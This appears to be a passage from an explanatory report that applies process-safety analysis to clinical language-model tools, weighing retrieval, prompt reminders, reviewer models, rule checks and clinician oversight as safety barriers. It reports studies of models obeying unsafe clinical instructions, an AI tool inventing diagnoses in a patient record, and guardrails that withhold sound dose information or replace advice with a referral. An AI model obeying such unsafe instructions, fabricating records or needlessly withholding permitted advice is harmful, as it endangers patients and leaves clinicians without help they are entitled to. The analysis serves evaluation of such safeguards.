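Many clinical tools search guidelines or drug references and add the passages they find to the prompt. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same models with and without guideline passages. According to an automated judge, the passages reduced the rate of invented content from 42% to 4%. This 10.5-fold reduction is apparently enough for LOPA credit.

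There are several reasons not to use that figure. The researchers calibrated the judge against human raters who could tell which answers came from the version with retrieval, so they treated the judge's accuracy scores only as supporting evidence. Invented content is also not the same as a dangerous answer. In the radiology tests by Wind and colleagues, one search reduced high-risk errors by a factor of only 1.25.

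Retrieval also fails the independence test, because the same model that may give a dangerous answer reads the retrieved passages, and it can misread them or apply them to the wrong patient. The search can also miss the relevant material before the model reads anything. In the guideline benchmark, the highest rate of finding that material among the top five results was 92%. Retrieval changes how often the model makes dangerous errors, so its effect belongs in the measured rate of dangerous answers.

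Retrieval's main benefit as a safeguard may be that people can check the sources. The share of answers with a citation that a program could trace to a retrieved source rose from zero to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. A clinician who opens the cited page can see whether it supports the dose, which helps her act as a barrier.

### A safety reminder in the prompt

A vendor can also add a sentence telling the model to put patient safety first. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this by testing 20 models on 501 variants of 50 invented scenarios and on 100 cases adapted from real discharge recommendations. Each case included an unsafe instruction, such as skipping follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. The model had to choose one of four actions, two of which were harmful.

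The instruction was worded either neutrally or with pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Some prompts also included a reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. The risk reduction factor in the last column is the rate without the reminder divided by the rate with it.

| Cases | Harmful choices without reminder | With reminder | Risk reduction factor |
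|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | 10.6% | 7.2% | 1.5 |
| Discharge cases | 46.6% | 24.5% | 1.9 |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% | 1.6 |

In LOPA terms, the reminder has a PFD of about 0.61. It would have had to cut harmful choices to about 1.7% to achieve a tenfold reduction. An earlier Mount Sinai study gave models questions containing made-up medical terms, and The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn* reports that a one-line warning cut the errors nearly in half, a factor of just under 2.

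The Mount Sinai team collected 10,096,800 outputs by running every combination of 601 cases, 21 framings of the instruction, four versions of the prompt (no reminder or one of three) and 20 models ten times. This total is a poor guide to how well the result applies elsewhere, because the outputs all come from the same 601 cases. The published 95% interval for the reduction, 6.4 to 6.5 percentage points, comes from a test that treats all the outputs as independent. The uncertainty is much greater for a hospital with different patients and different unsafe instructions.

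*Communications Medicine* published the study online on 26 September 2026. Market Business News, reporting on that version, describes all the models as open-weight, but the preprint also lists proprietary ones. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. In 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs, the model's choices all fell into the same category. In some of the other groups, the model switched between safe and harmful choices, so one safe answer did not guarantee that the next would be safe. A model could also make the same harmful choice in all ten runs, so consistency alone does not show that a model is safe.

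Omar and colleagues point out that they used multiple-choice questions outside any deployed system, did not test clinicians on the same cases, and covered one generation of models. In the published paper, they describe the work as a proof of concept that does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems. The factor of 1.6 has the same limits. A list of options that includes asking for help may also make the safe choice easier to find than it would be in free text.

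The reminder takes almost no effort to add and prevented about four in ten harmful choices, so leaving it out would be hard to justify. But it acts inside the model, so it cannot be independent of the model's errors. If the hospital measured its 2% rate of dangerous answers with the reminder already in the prompt, treating the reminder as an additional barrier would count its benefit twice. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced harmful AI choices* reports that the researchers regard the reminder as one safeguard among others and advise repeating the tests after every model update.

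### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can look for errors that nobody has written a rule for, including a wrong interval or a missing warning. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, built a guardrail of this kind for chatbots that answer patients' questions. It works in four steps:

1. A small model, Phi-3.5, sorts the question into one of six risk categories and, if necessary, asks the patient about matters such as age, pregnancy and symptoms.
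2. Fixed rules turn the result into instructions, for example not to prescribe, and GPT-4o-mini writes an answer that should follow them.
3. Two evaluators, both running on Llama 3.1, score the answer. One scores clinical risk on a scale inspired by ISO 14971, and the other scores the risk of invented or inconsistent content.
4. The software releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it has the answer revised or blocks it.

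The whole process takes 13.8 seconds on average. Nasarian and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed GPT-4o-mini alone and other baseline models on three sets of test questions.

One of the CareGuardAI researchers' examples raises doubts about what counts as a "better" answer. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini, used alone, answers that she should consult her healthcare provider, that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), and that higher doses are typically not advised. The researchers give this answer a clinical risk score of 4. CareGuardAI's answer also refers her to a professional but leaves out the details about doses, even though they agree with the guidelines the researchers cite. Extra caution may be defensible for a chatbot that talks to patients,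 but an answer like this would not help a doctor who asked for a dose.

The evaluators are separate from the model that writes the answer, which is an advantage over a reminder, though two language models may share gaps in knowledge. Their dependability is harder to establish, because a score of 2 is a model's judgment on a scale and has no fixed relation to a probability of failure on demand (PFD). To claim credit for the evaluators as a safety barrier, a hospital would have to give them a set of known dangerous answers and count how many they release. Auditors can read the scores and reasons the evaluators generate, but they cannot trace a score to a rule as they can with a dose limit.

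Published gains from adding more models are often modest. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, a system of several language-model agents had lower rates of invented content (20.6% against 33.6%) and omissions (24.5% against 38.5%) than a single model, both reductions by a factor of 1.6. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran also tried adding a critic that scored cases before the fixed checks. It distinguished good outputs from bad ones only slightly better than chance (0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and it added nothing to their best set of rules.

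A reviewer might still achieve a probability of failure on demand below 0.1 for a narrow hazard, such as a weekly drug ordered daily, but a fixed limit is cheaper, faster and easier to test for that hazard. Reviewers are most useful for errors that no fixed rule covers, but their miss rate is also hardest to measure for those errors.

### Treatment errors with no external check

Safety engineers generally prefer a control that works regardless of how the controlled equipment behaves. By that principle, a fixed check outside the model is preferable to a reviewing model, and both are preferable to a reminder in the prompt. However, a fixed check needs something reliable to compare the model's answer with.

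A separate program can check the answers of the insulin chatbot in Aftab's thesis against its dose formula by recalculating the dose. The program would reproduce the overdose if it used the same misread weight, but if it took the weight from the clinic's own records, it would get the right dose and could block the chatbot's answer.

A patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may also have a weak heart. If her blood pressure is falling, more fluid may raise it or may flood her lungs, and a drug that narrows the blood vessels also carries risks. A fixed check can block an impossible infusion rate or a sudden tenfold change in dose, but it cannot establish whether this patient needs fluid or the drug in the next hour, because no lookup table contains the answer. To check the recommendation fully, a programmer would have to solve the same clinical problem as the model.

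Even the outcome may not show who was right. If the patient gets worse, the treatment may have been wrong, or the infection may have been too severe for any treatment to work. This makes it hard to assemble the set of known dangerous answers needed to measure PFD. For such decisions, the hospital can use fixed limits to remove extreme errors, but clinicians have to provide most of the remaining protection.

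When the trip shuts the feed, the pressure tank is safe and the plant loses some production. But a patient with sepsis still needs treatment after a check blocks a recommendation, and the delay may injure her. In the NOHARM cases, giving no advice would have risked severe harm more often than the worst model's advice did. Blocking an answer is therefore safe only if someone can provide a better one in time.

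### The cost of false alarms

A stricter check misses fewer dangerous recommendations but blocks more good ones. Because most recommendations are good, even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 200 are dangerous.

| Setting | Dangerous answers missed | Good answers blocked | Correct alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are correct |
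|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30% | 1% | 140 | 98 | 59% |
| Medium | 20% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Strict | 10% | 15% | 180 | 1,470 | 11% |

Only the strict setting reaches the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) requires. Compared with the loose setting, it stops 40 more dangerous answers and adds 1,372 false alarms, or about 34 for each extra dangerous answer stopped. If each alarm takes a pharmacist five minutes, the yearly workload rises from about 20 hours to about 138.

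The workload also depends on the model. In the tests by Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, the checks let through over 99% of the outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fewer than half of those from the much smaller Qwen 7B. Both had low violation rates after supervision, so a hospital comparing only those rates would overlook the extra work that Qwen would create for its staff. None of the 20 withheld outputs that the physician reviewed was harmful, but all lacked critical information because the program had replaced the advice with a message to consult a provider.

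Many hospital systems let clinicians override alarms, and frequent false alarms give them a reason to do so. Suppose clinicians wrongly dismiss 5% of correct alarms at the loose setting but 30% at the strict one, where eight or nine alarms in ten are false. Counting missed answers and dismissed alarms, the loose check fails for 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5% of dangerous answers, and the strict check for 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%. The strict setting therefore gives less protection, even though it was the only one that qualified for credit when the check was assessed on its own.

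Clinicians can disregard alerts even when most of them are sound. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial, a language model issued red alerts for clinician documentation it classified as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to these alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A hospital therefore cannot claim the software's own probability of failure on demand for an alert that clinicians can dismiss. It has to measure how often the software and the clinician together stop the dangerous order.

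## Clinician review as a safety barrier

In most clinical uses of language models, the last check on a wrong answer is a person who reads it. The dosing example assumes that the clinician misses 20% of the dangerous proposals that pass the rule check. Varying this figure across its possible range changed the estimated harm more than varying any other input to the fault tree. The process industries also rely on people as barriers and have customary figures for how often those people fail.

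### The customary figure for a plant operator

Suppose the pressure tank has no automatic trip. An alarm sounds when the pressure is too high, and an operator has to close the feed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive typically assumes a probability of 0.1 that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. If the plant takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them, it may achieve 0.01, the lowest probability the Executive accepts.

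These figures are conventions, and a plant must justify using them. A clinician reading a proposed dose works under different conditions from those HSE describes for safety-related alarms.

| Plant operator | Clinician reading a proposed dose |
|---|---|
| The alarm is obvious and easy to tell from others | A wrong dose can look just like a right one |
| The response is simple, written down and always the same | The response depends on the drug and the patient |
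| The alarm is independent of the process control system | The clinician reads an explanation by the model that proposed the dose |
| The plant states and verifies the operator's workload | The workload varies with how busy the ward is |

The most important difference is that the operator responds to an alarm, while the clinician has to notice an error without one. The figure of 0.1 might suit a clinician responding to a clear warning from the rule check, but in the fault tree she has to catch the errors that the check did not flag.

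The clinician is also less independent than the table suggests. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, pointed out in a presentation that operators both control the process and reduce its risks, which makes their independence hard to demonstrate. On the ward, the same doctor may type the question, read the answer and place the order. If she is mistaken about the patient's weight when she asks, she will probably find the resulting dose plausible.

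### A HEART estimate for checking a dose

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of human error in a particular task. A common method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a base error probability, and then identifies conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom.

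The analyst also judges how fully each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Nurse-Task Matching Decision Support System Based on FSPC-HEART Method* gives the formula, in which m is the maximum multiplier and a is the judged proportion:

error probability = base probability × the product of [(m − 1) × a + 1] over all conditions

A condition that is absent (a = 0) multiplies the base by 1, and one that is fully present multiplies it by m.

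*Estimating the impact of label design* (Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) provides a possible base error probability for the dosing example. Eight experienced nurses in Bogotá assessed a scenario in which a nurse prepares and gives two drugs in a neonatal intensive care unit. They classified this as a familiar, highly practised task with time to correct errors, for which the study uses a base probability of 0.002.

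Suppose a ward clinician is fairly rushed, gets interrupted and seldom learns whether the doses she approved were right. The proportions below are invented.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Factor applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 1/2 | 6 |
| Poor feedback | 4 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Distraction | 4 | 1/3 | 2 |

The estimate is 0.002 × 6 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.06, which is lower than the customary 0.1. Using it in the fault tree would reduce the expected number of patients harmed from 1.2 to about 0.4 a year.

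But the result depends heavily on the task type chosen. Some of the nurses preferred the category for complex tasks that need a high level of understanding and skill, partly because the scenario left too little time to correct an error. Checking a dose for a patient with failing kidneys arguably fits that category better. In HEART's original tables, it has a base probability of 0.16, which is 80 times as high. Time pressure alone would then raise the estimate to 0.96, and all three conditions would raise it to 4.8, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

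The multipliers have reasonable support as general facts about human performance. Bell and Williams screened about 25,000 papers and other sources, found 180 papers with usable error data, and concluded that 32 of the 38 original conditions and their multipliers could be kept. They consider it well established that these conditions affect performance, but less certain by how much.

Complete HEART estimates are less precise. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a validation study in which, at best, about 77% of HEART estimates fell within a factor of ten of the observed error rate. For an estimate of 0.06, that range is 0.006 to 0.6, so the clinician could be an excellent barrier or could miss more than half of the errors.

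There is even less evidence to support using HEART for medical tasks. The nurses' ratings implied that a clearer drug label would cut the probability of error by more than 40%, but nobody counted actual errors with either label. Chadwick and Fallon (2012) applied a modified HEART in radiotherapy in *Human reliability assessment of a critical nursing task* and identified cheap, easy improvements. Finding such improvements is a safer use of the method than producing a PFD. HSE warns in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that HEART requires expert application and is subject to user error. HEART also has no multiplier for fluent but wrong advice, so its estimate omits the main way a language model could mislead the clinician.

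### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment or other evidence should overrule it. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a randomized trial, first released as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and then published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources.

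The 22 physicians in the control group received the model's six recommendations unmodified, and these contained no errors. For the other 22 physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
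| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The trial compared physicians who received flawed advice from a model with physicians who received good advice. No group worked without a model, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have on their own.

A PFD would be the number of wrong recommendations that physicians accepted divided by the number they faced, so the loss of accuracy is not a PFD either. The averages in the table also include three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If both groups averaged 90.5% on those three, the physicians with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the other three (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), which is 29 points below the control group.

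Some of the physicians never saw the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If those who did account for the whole 29 points, wrong advice misled them in about 0.29 / 0.7 = 41% of cases. This rough estimate uses unadjusted averages, but it suggests a PFD nearer 0.4 than 0.1 for these diagnostic cases. A clinician with that PFD in the dosing example would let through 24 dangerous orders a year instead of 12.

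Studies of other kinds of automated advice also give figures above 0.1. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and one in ten cases led to unnecessary treatment.

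None of these studies involved doses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can recognise a tenfold overdose of a familiar drug at a glance, but she has to know methotrexate or look it up to catch a wrong dosing interval. The hospital therefore needs separate miss rates for different kinds of error.

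### What team accuracy leaves out

Many more studies have measured how accurate clinicians are when they work with a model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis of these studies (Wang and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) found that clinicians working with a model did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI help did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports the same pattern in kidney medicine. The right diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of cases for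 clinicians alone, 57.5% for clinicians with help from a model and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

Clinicians may catch some of a model's errors even when their review lowers overall accuracy. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A clinician corrects 50 of the 100 wrong answers but replaces 60 of the right ones with wrong ones. She stopped half of the model's errors, so her probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.5, but the team gets 890 answers right, 10 fewer than the model alone.

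The fault tree for the dosing model has no branch for those 60 new errors, because its top event covers only doses that the model proposed. A hospital deciding whether to require review has to count these errors too and consider their severity, since 60 slightly low doses could matter less than one fatal overdose.

### Rare errors and dismissed alerts

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. In the dosing example with the loose rule check, only about one in 160 proposals that reach the clinician is dangerous. If she reads eight proposals a day, she sees a dangerous one about every 20 working days.

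The radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, and that was enough for most of them to make mistakes. A clinician who has approved 160 good doses in a row has more reason to trust the next one. She also knows that nobody is testing her, so the trials may underestimate how many rare errors she would miss. On the other hand, the physicians in the trial worked only from a written case and could not examine or question a patient.

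A software alert can direct attention to the rare bad proposal, but clinicians may dismiss the alert, as they sometimes did with red alerts in the primary care trial. They can also trust an alert too much. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

An override rate alone does not show whether clinicians are assessing alarms or dismissing them unread. At the strict setting of the rule check, 89% of the alarms are false. A clinician who overrides 89% of them may have judged every one correctly. If she dismisses alarms without reading them, however, she also overrides 89% of the correct ones. To distinguish the two cases, pharmacists have to review a sample of the overridden alarms and count how many were correct.

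HSE advises plants to raise alarms only for matters that deserve an operator's attention, and to present no more alarms than the operator can act on. A hospital following this advice would remove alerts that clinicians nearly always override for good reason, even though a few dangerous orders might then go unflagged.

### An invented diagnosis in London

A case from 2025 shows that a reviewer can notice an error and still fail to stop it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), published in *Fortune*, describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he had never had diabetes. His record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The summary left out the severe tonsillitis that had taken him to hospital and instead recorded chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs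 and doses. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, told *Fortune* that a medical summariser at the man's general practice had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was then distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". Noble called it "a one-off case of human error" and said that a person had to review every document before it was filed.

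The summariser detected the error, and detection is the part of the barrier that the trials measure. The barrier still failed because the correction never reached the record. In its guidance on alarms, HSE counts the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out as parts of the same safety function. An operator who recognises the alarm but closes the wrong valve has failed on demand. A hospital measuring the PFD of its clinicians therefore has to check what they finally ordered or saved, not just whether they noticed the error.

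We cannot estimate a failure rate from one incident, because nobody has published how many bad summaries the practice's reviewers corrected. But distraction is a normal part of the work, and HEART already has a multiplier for it. Another NHS worker told *Fortune* that such mistakes were "fairly inevitable" if a system produced completely inaccurate summaries. Reviewers who face more errors will let more of them through, even if their PFD stays the same.

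### What a clinician can add

A nurse about to take the man's blood discovered the error by questioning the diagnosis and asking him about it. A second model given the same record would have had no evidence that he wasn't diabetic, because its only information would have been the false entry.

The strongest argument for using a clinician as a barrier is that clinicians have access to the patient. A doctor checking the proposal for daily methotrexate can ask the patient how he takes his tablets, phone his pharmacy or repeat a kidney test. She can see that he is frail or that his recorded weight is implausible. In the medication reviews by Normand and colleagues, many of the model's failures came from applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient or from misunderstanding how the NHS works. Clinicians can often recognise both kinds of error.

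*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) acknowledges that models alone can outperform people with access to the same models on complex reasoning tasks, but points out that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. This criticism is fair, because a written case already contains the facts that a clinician would have to find.

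A clinician can also decide on a replacement when the rule check blocks a recommendation.

These advantages help only if the clinician uses them. If she reads the proposal on a screen down the corridor from the patient and accepts it, she has no more information than the model.

### Design changes tested with clinicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of one way to make reviewers more alert. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

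The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but a gain at the lower end of the interval would make little practical difference, and the score does not measure how many wrong recommendations the physicians accepted. The traffic light also creates a new failure mode. If all three models fail to detect the same error, a green light could make the physician less careful than she would have been without it.

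The evidence for other measures is weaker. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing, techniques that make people stop and question their first impression, did not reduce diagnostic error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an algorithm's decision do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's answer.

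Careful review takes time, and hospitals often adopt language models to save time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial that 17 physicians completed at Kyoto University Hospital. Those who reviewed and edited a model's draft finished discharge summaries an average of 59 seconds sooner than those who wrote from scratch, with a 95% interval from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. If careful review uses up most of the time the model saves, a hospital that expects large savings pressures its clinicians to review less carefully.

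A hospital could measure its clinicians' miss rate by adding proposals known to be wrong to a simulated ward round, much as technicians test a valve by creating the condition it should respond to. If clinicians miss about 20%, the hospital would need roughly 250 independent wrong proposals to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. The wrong proposals would have to be rare among good ones, or the measured miss rate would be too low.

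### The reviewer as the bearer of blame

Critics object that requiring a human check can shift the blame for a model's errors to a person who has little chance of catching them all. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal claims, published *Closing the AI Liability Gap*. According to the newsletter rationals, the society argues that British product liability law does not clearly treat AI systems as products, so their developers are likely to escape the strict liability that applies to a defective device. An injured patient would normally have to sue the clinician or the NHS for negligence. The society calls this a "liability sink".

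The society has an interest in reducing claims against its members, but the legal problem it describes exists regardless. A doctor who approves a wrong dose is answerable for it even if the hospital gave her thirty seconds to check it and the vendor never disclosed how often its model makes errors with that drug.

There are good reasons to keep clinicians responsible for what they order. Patients need someone who can explain a decision, and a doctor who must answer for an order has a reason to read it. Senior doctors already answer for their juniors' proposals, but they usually know a junior's weak points and can ask how the junior reached a conclusion. A clinician using a model needs comparable information about where it tends to fail.

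Making a clinician responsible for checking the model's answers does not show that the check works. Amoei and colleagues observe that guidance on clinical AI regularly calls for a person to oversee the model but seldom explains when that person should step in or how a hospital could check that the oversight is effective. A hospital that writes "the clinician reviews every answer" in its safety documents has assigned a duty, but it still needs to measure how often clinicians miss the model's errors before it can enter a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the review in the fault tree.

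Blame can also stop an investigation too early. If investigators call the London case a human error, they may only remind the summariser to take more care. An engineer would also ask why the software let someone save an uncorrected draft after starting to edit it. If the software kept only the edited version, or asked the reviewer to confirm the diagnoses before filing, a distracted reviewer would be less likely to make the same mistake.

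## Combining barriers that do not fail independently

The estimate of 12 dangerous orders a year in the dosing model's fault tree relies on multiplying two miss rates, 30% for the rule check and 20% for the clinician. If the hospital measured these rates separately, the estimate is right only when the barriers fail independently, and there are good reasons to expect they do not.

### The exact rule and its limits

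For any two barriers A and B, the probability that both miss a dangerous answer is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(B given A) is the share of answers missed by A that B also misses. A and B fail independently when this share equals B's overall miss rate, P(B).

In this example, which uses invented counts, a hospital tests its clinicians on all 200 dangerous answers from one year, including those the rule check would block. The clinicians miss 40, or 20%, the same rate as in the fault tree.

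| | Clinician misses | Clinician catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check misses | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Rule check catches | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The clinicians miss 50% of the answers that get past the check but only 7% of those it blocks, which they would never see in normal use. Dangerous orders therefore come to 200 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 a year instead of 12, and harmed patients rise from 1.2 to 3. The two barriers together have a risk reduction factor of less than 7, compared with the earlier estimate of about 17. Both measurements were correct, but multiplying them wrongly assumed that the barriers fail independently.

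A hospital that knows only the two separate probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) can still set bounds on the combined PFD. Two barriers cannot both fail more often than the better one fails, so the upper bound is the smaller of the two PFDs. Here that is 0.2, or 40 dangerous orders and 4 harmed patients a year. The lower bound is P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if the sum is negative, as it is here. The separate tests are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 4 harmed patients a year. Planning for the upper bound is safe, but it gives the rule check no credit for any protection it adds.

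### The beta factor

Engineers meet the same problem when they duplicate hardware, since a second, identical trip gives no protection against a wrong limit set in both. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures has a common cause and disables every channel at once, while the remaining failures are independent. For two channels with the same PFD, p:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

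With p = 0.01 and an illustrative β of 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Multiplying the two PFDs would have given 0.0001. The second trip makes the accident about 9 times rarer, whereas it would make it 100 times rarer if the two channels failed independently. Better components hardly change this factor, because the first term dominates, and the factor can never exceed 1/β. Engineers usually set β by judgment, based on things like how well the channels are separated and whether the same people maintain them.

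The beta-factor model suits copies of the same component. If a hospital runs the same language model twice and the software always picks the most probable token, β is close to 1, because the second run repeats the errors of the first. The beta-factor model suits the rule check and the clinician less well, because they have different PFDs and share only some causes of failure, such as a wrong weight in the patient's record. The team can add a cause like this to the fault tree as a separate event, as with the clogged pipe, and keep β for common causes it cannot identify.

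### Why difficult cases create dependence

Two barriers can also fail together without sharing parts or data, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for software in 1985.

The rule check misses all 40 dangerous answers with a wrong interval and 20 of the other 160. Suppose clinicians miss 71% of the wrong intervals, because the amount looks normal, and 7% of the other errors. Within each group, neither barrier's result depends on the other's. Yet both barriers miss 40 × 0.71 + 20 × 0.07, or about 30 answers a year, as in the table above. The increase from 12 to 30 comes entirely from mixing easy errors with hard ones.

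Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that separate teams write for the same task. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that two programs both fail is:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the teams work separately. For two barriers of different kinds, the covariance of their miss rates replaces the variance. In the dosing example, the product is 0.06 and the covariance is 0.09, so the true probability that both barriers miss is 0.15.

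The covariance can be negative if each barrier is strong where the other is weak, and both then fail together less often than independent barriers would. For example, technicians might test two valves once a year, six months apart. With failure rate λ and test interval τ, the average probability that both are stuck is then (λτ)² × 5/24, which is less than the (λτ)²/4 obtained by multiplying their PFDs. If the technicians test both valves on the same day, both are most likely to be stuck just before the next test, and the average probability rises to (λτ)²/3.

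In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately developed versions of a program fail independently. As Amoei and colleagues recount, the experiment ran one million tests on each of 27 versions. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A second version may still be worth having, but engineers cannot calculate its benefit by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

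The hospital can also use the table to decide where to spend its effort. The weekly dose limit described earlier would catch 36 of the 40 wrong intervals, leaving 4 × 0.71 + 20 × 0.07, or about 4 dangerous orders a year. The check's misses would fall from 60 to 24, a factor of 2.5, but dangerous orders would fall from 30 to 4, a factor of 7, because the limit catches errors that clinicians also tend to miss.

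### Physicians and models on the same cases

The largest comparison of clinicians' errors with models' errors initially looks encouraging. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five models 2,133 written cases for which physicians had already submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. When two models were both wrong, they named the same wrong diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did. Combining physicians' and models' lists gave better results than using either kind alone.

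The same data also show that physicians' misses are not independent of the models' misses. A physician's list omitted the right diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases that a model had missed, depending on the model. For pooled lists from five physicians, the miss rate was 22% overall and 35% to 45% in the cases that a model had missed. A fault tree that used the overall rates would underestimate the joint failure rate by up to half.

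These findings are consistent with each other if physicians and models both misdiagnose hard cases but make different errors. When a clinician and a model reach different wrong diagnoses, the hospital can treat the disagreement as a warning and ask another doctor, but it has no such warning when they reach the same wrong diagnosis. The hospital benefits from the difference in errors only if the clinician reaches a diagnosis before reading the model's.

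The models in this comparison, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones. Zöller and colleagues consider their measured gains an upper estimate of what clinics could expect.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a less reassuring result for a newer model on a much smaller set of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong diagnosis in 4 of 40 cases. Working without the model, most of the senior physicians were wrong in 17 cases, including all 4 that the model got wrong, so the group's own first judgment would have caught none of the model's errors. If the errors were independent, the chance of this overlap would be less than 3%. After consulting the model, the senior group got one of the four right. Four errors are far too few to estimate a PFD, and rare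 diseases are an extreme test.

### What happens when one sees the other's answer

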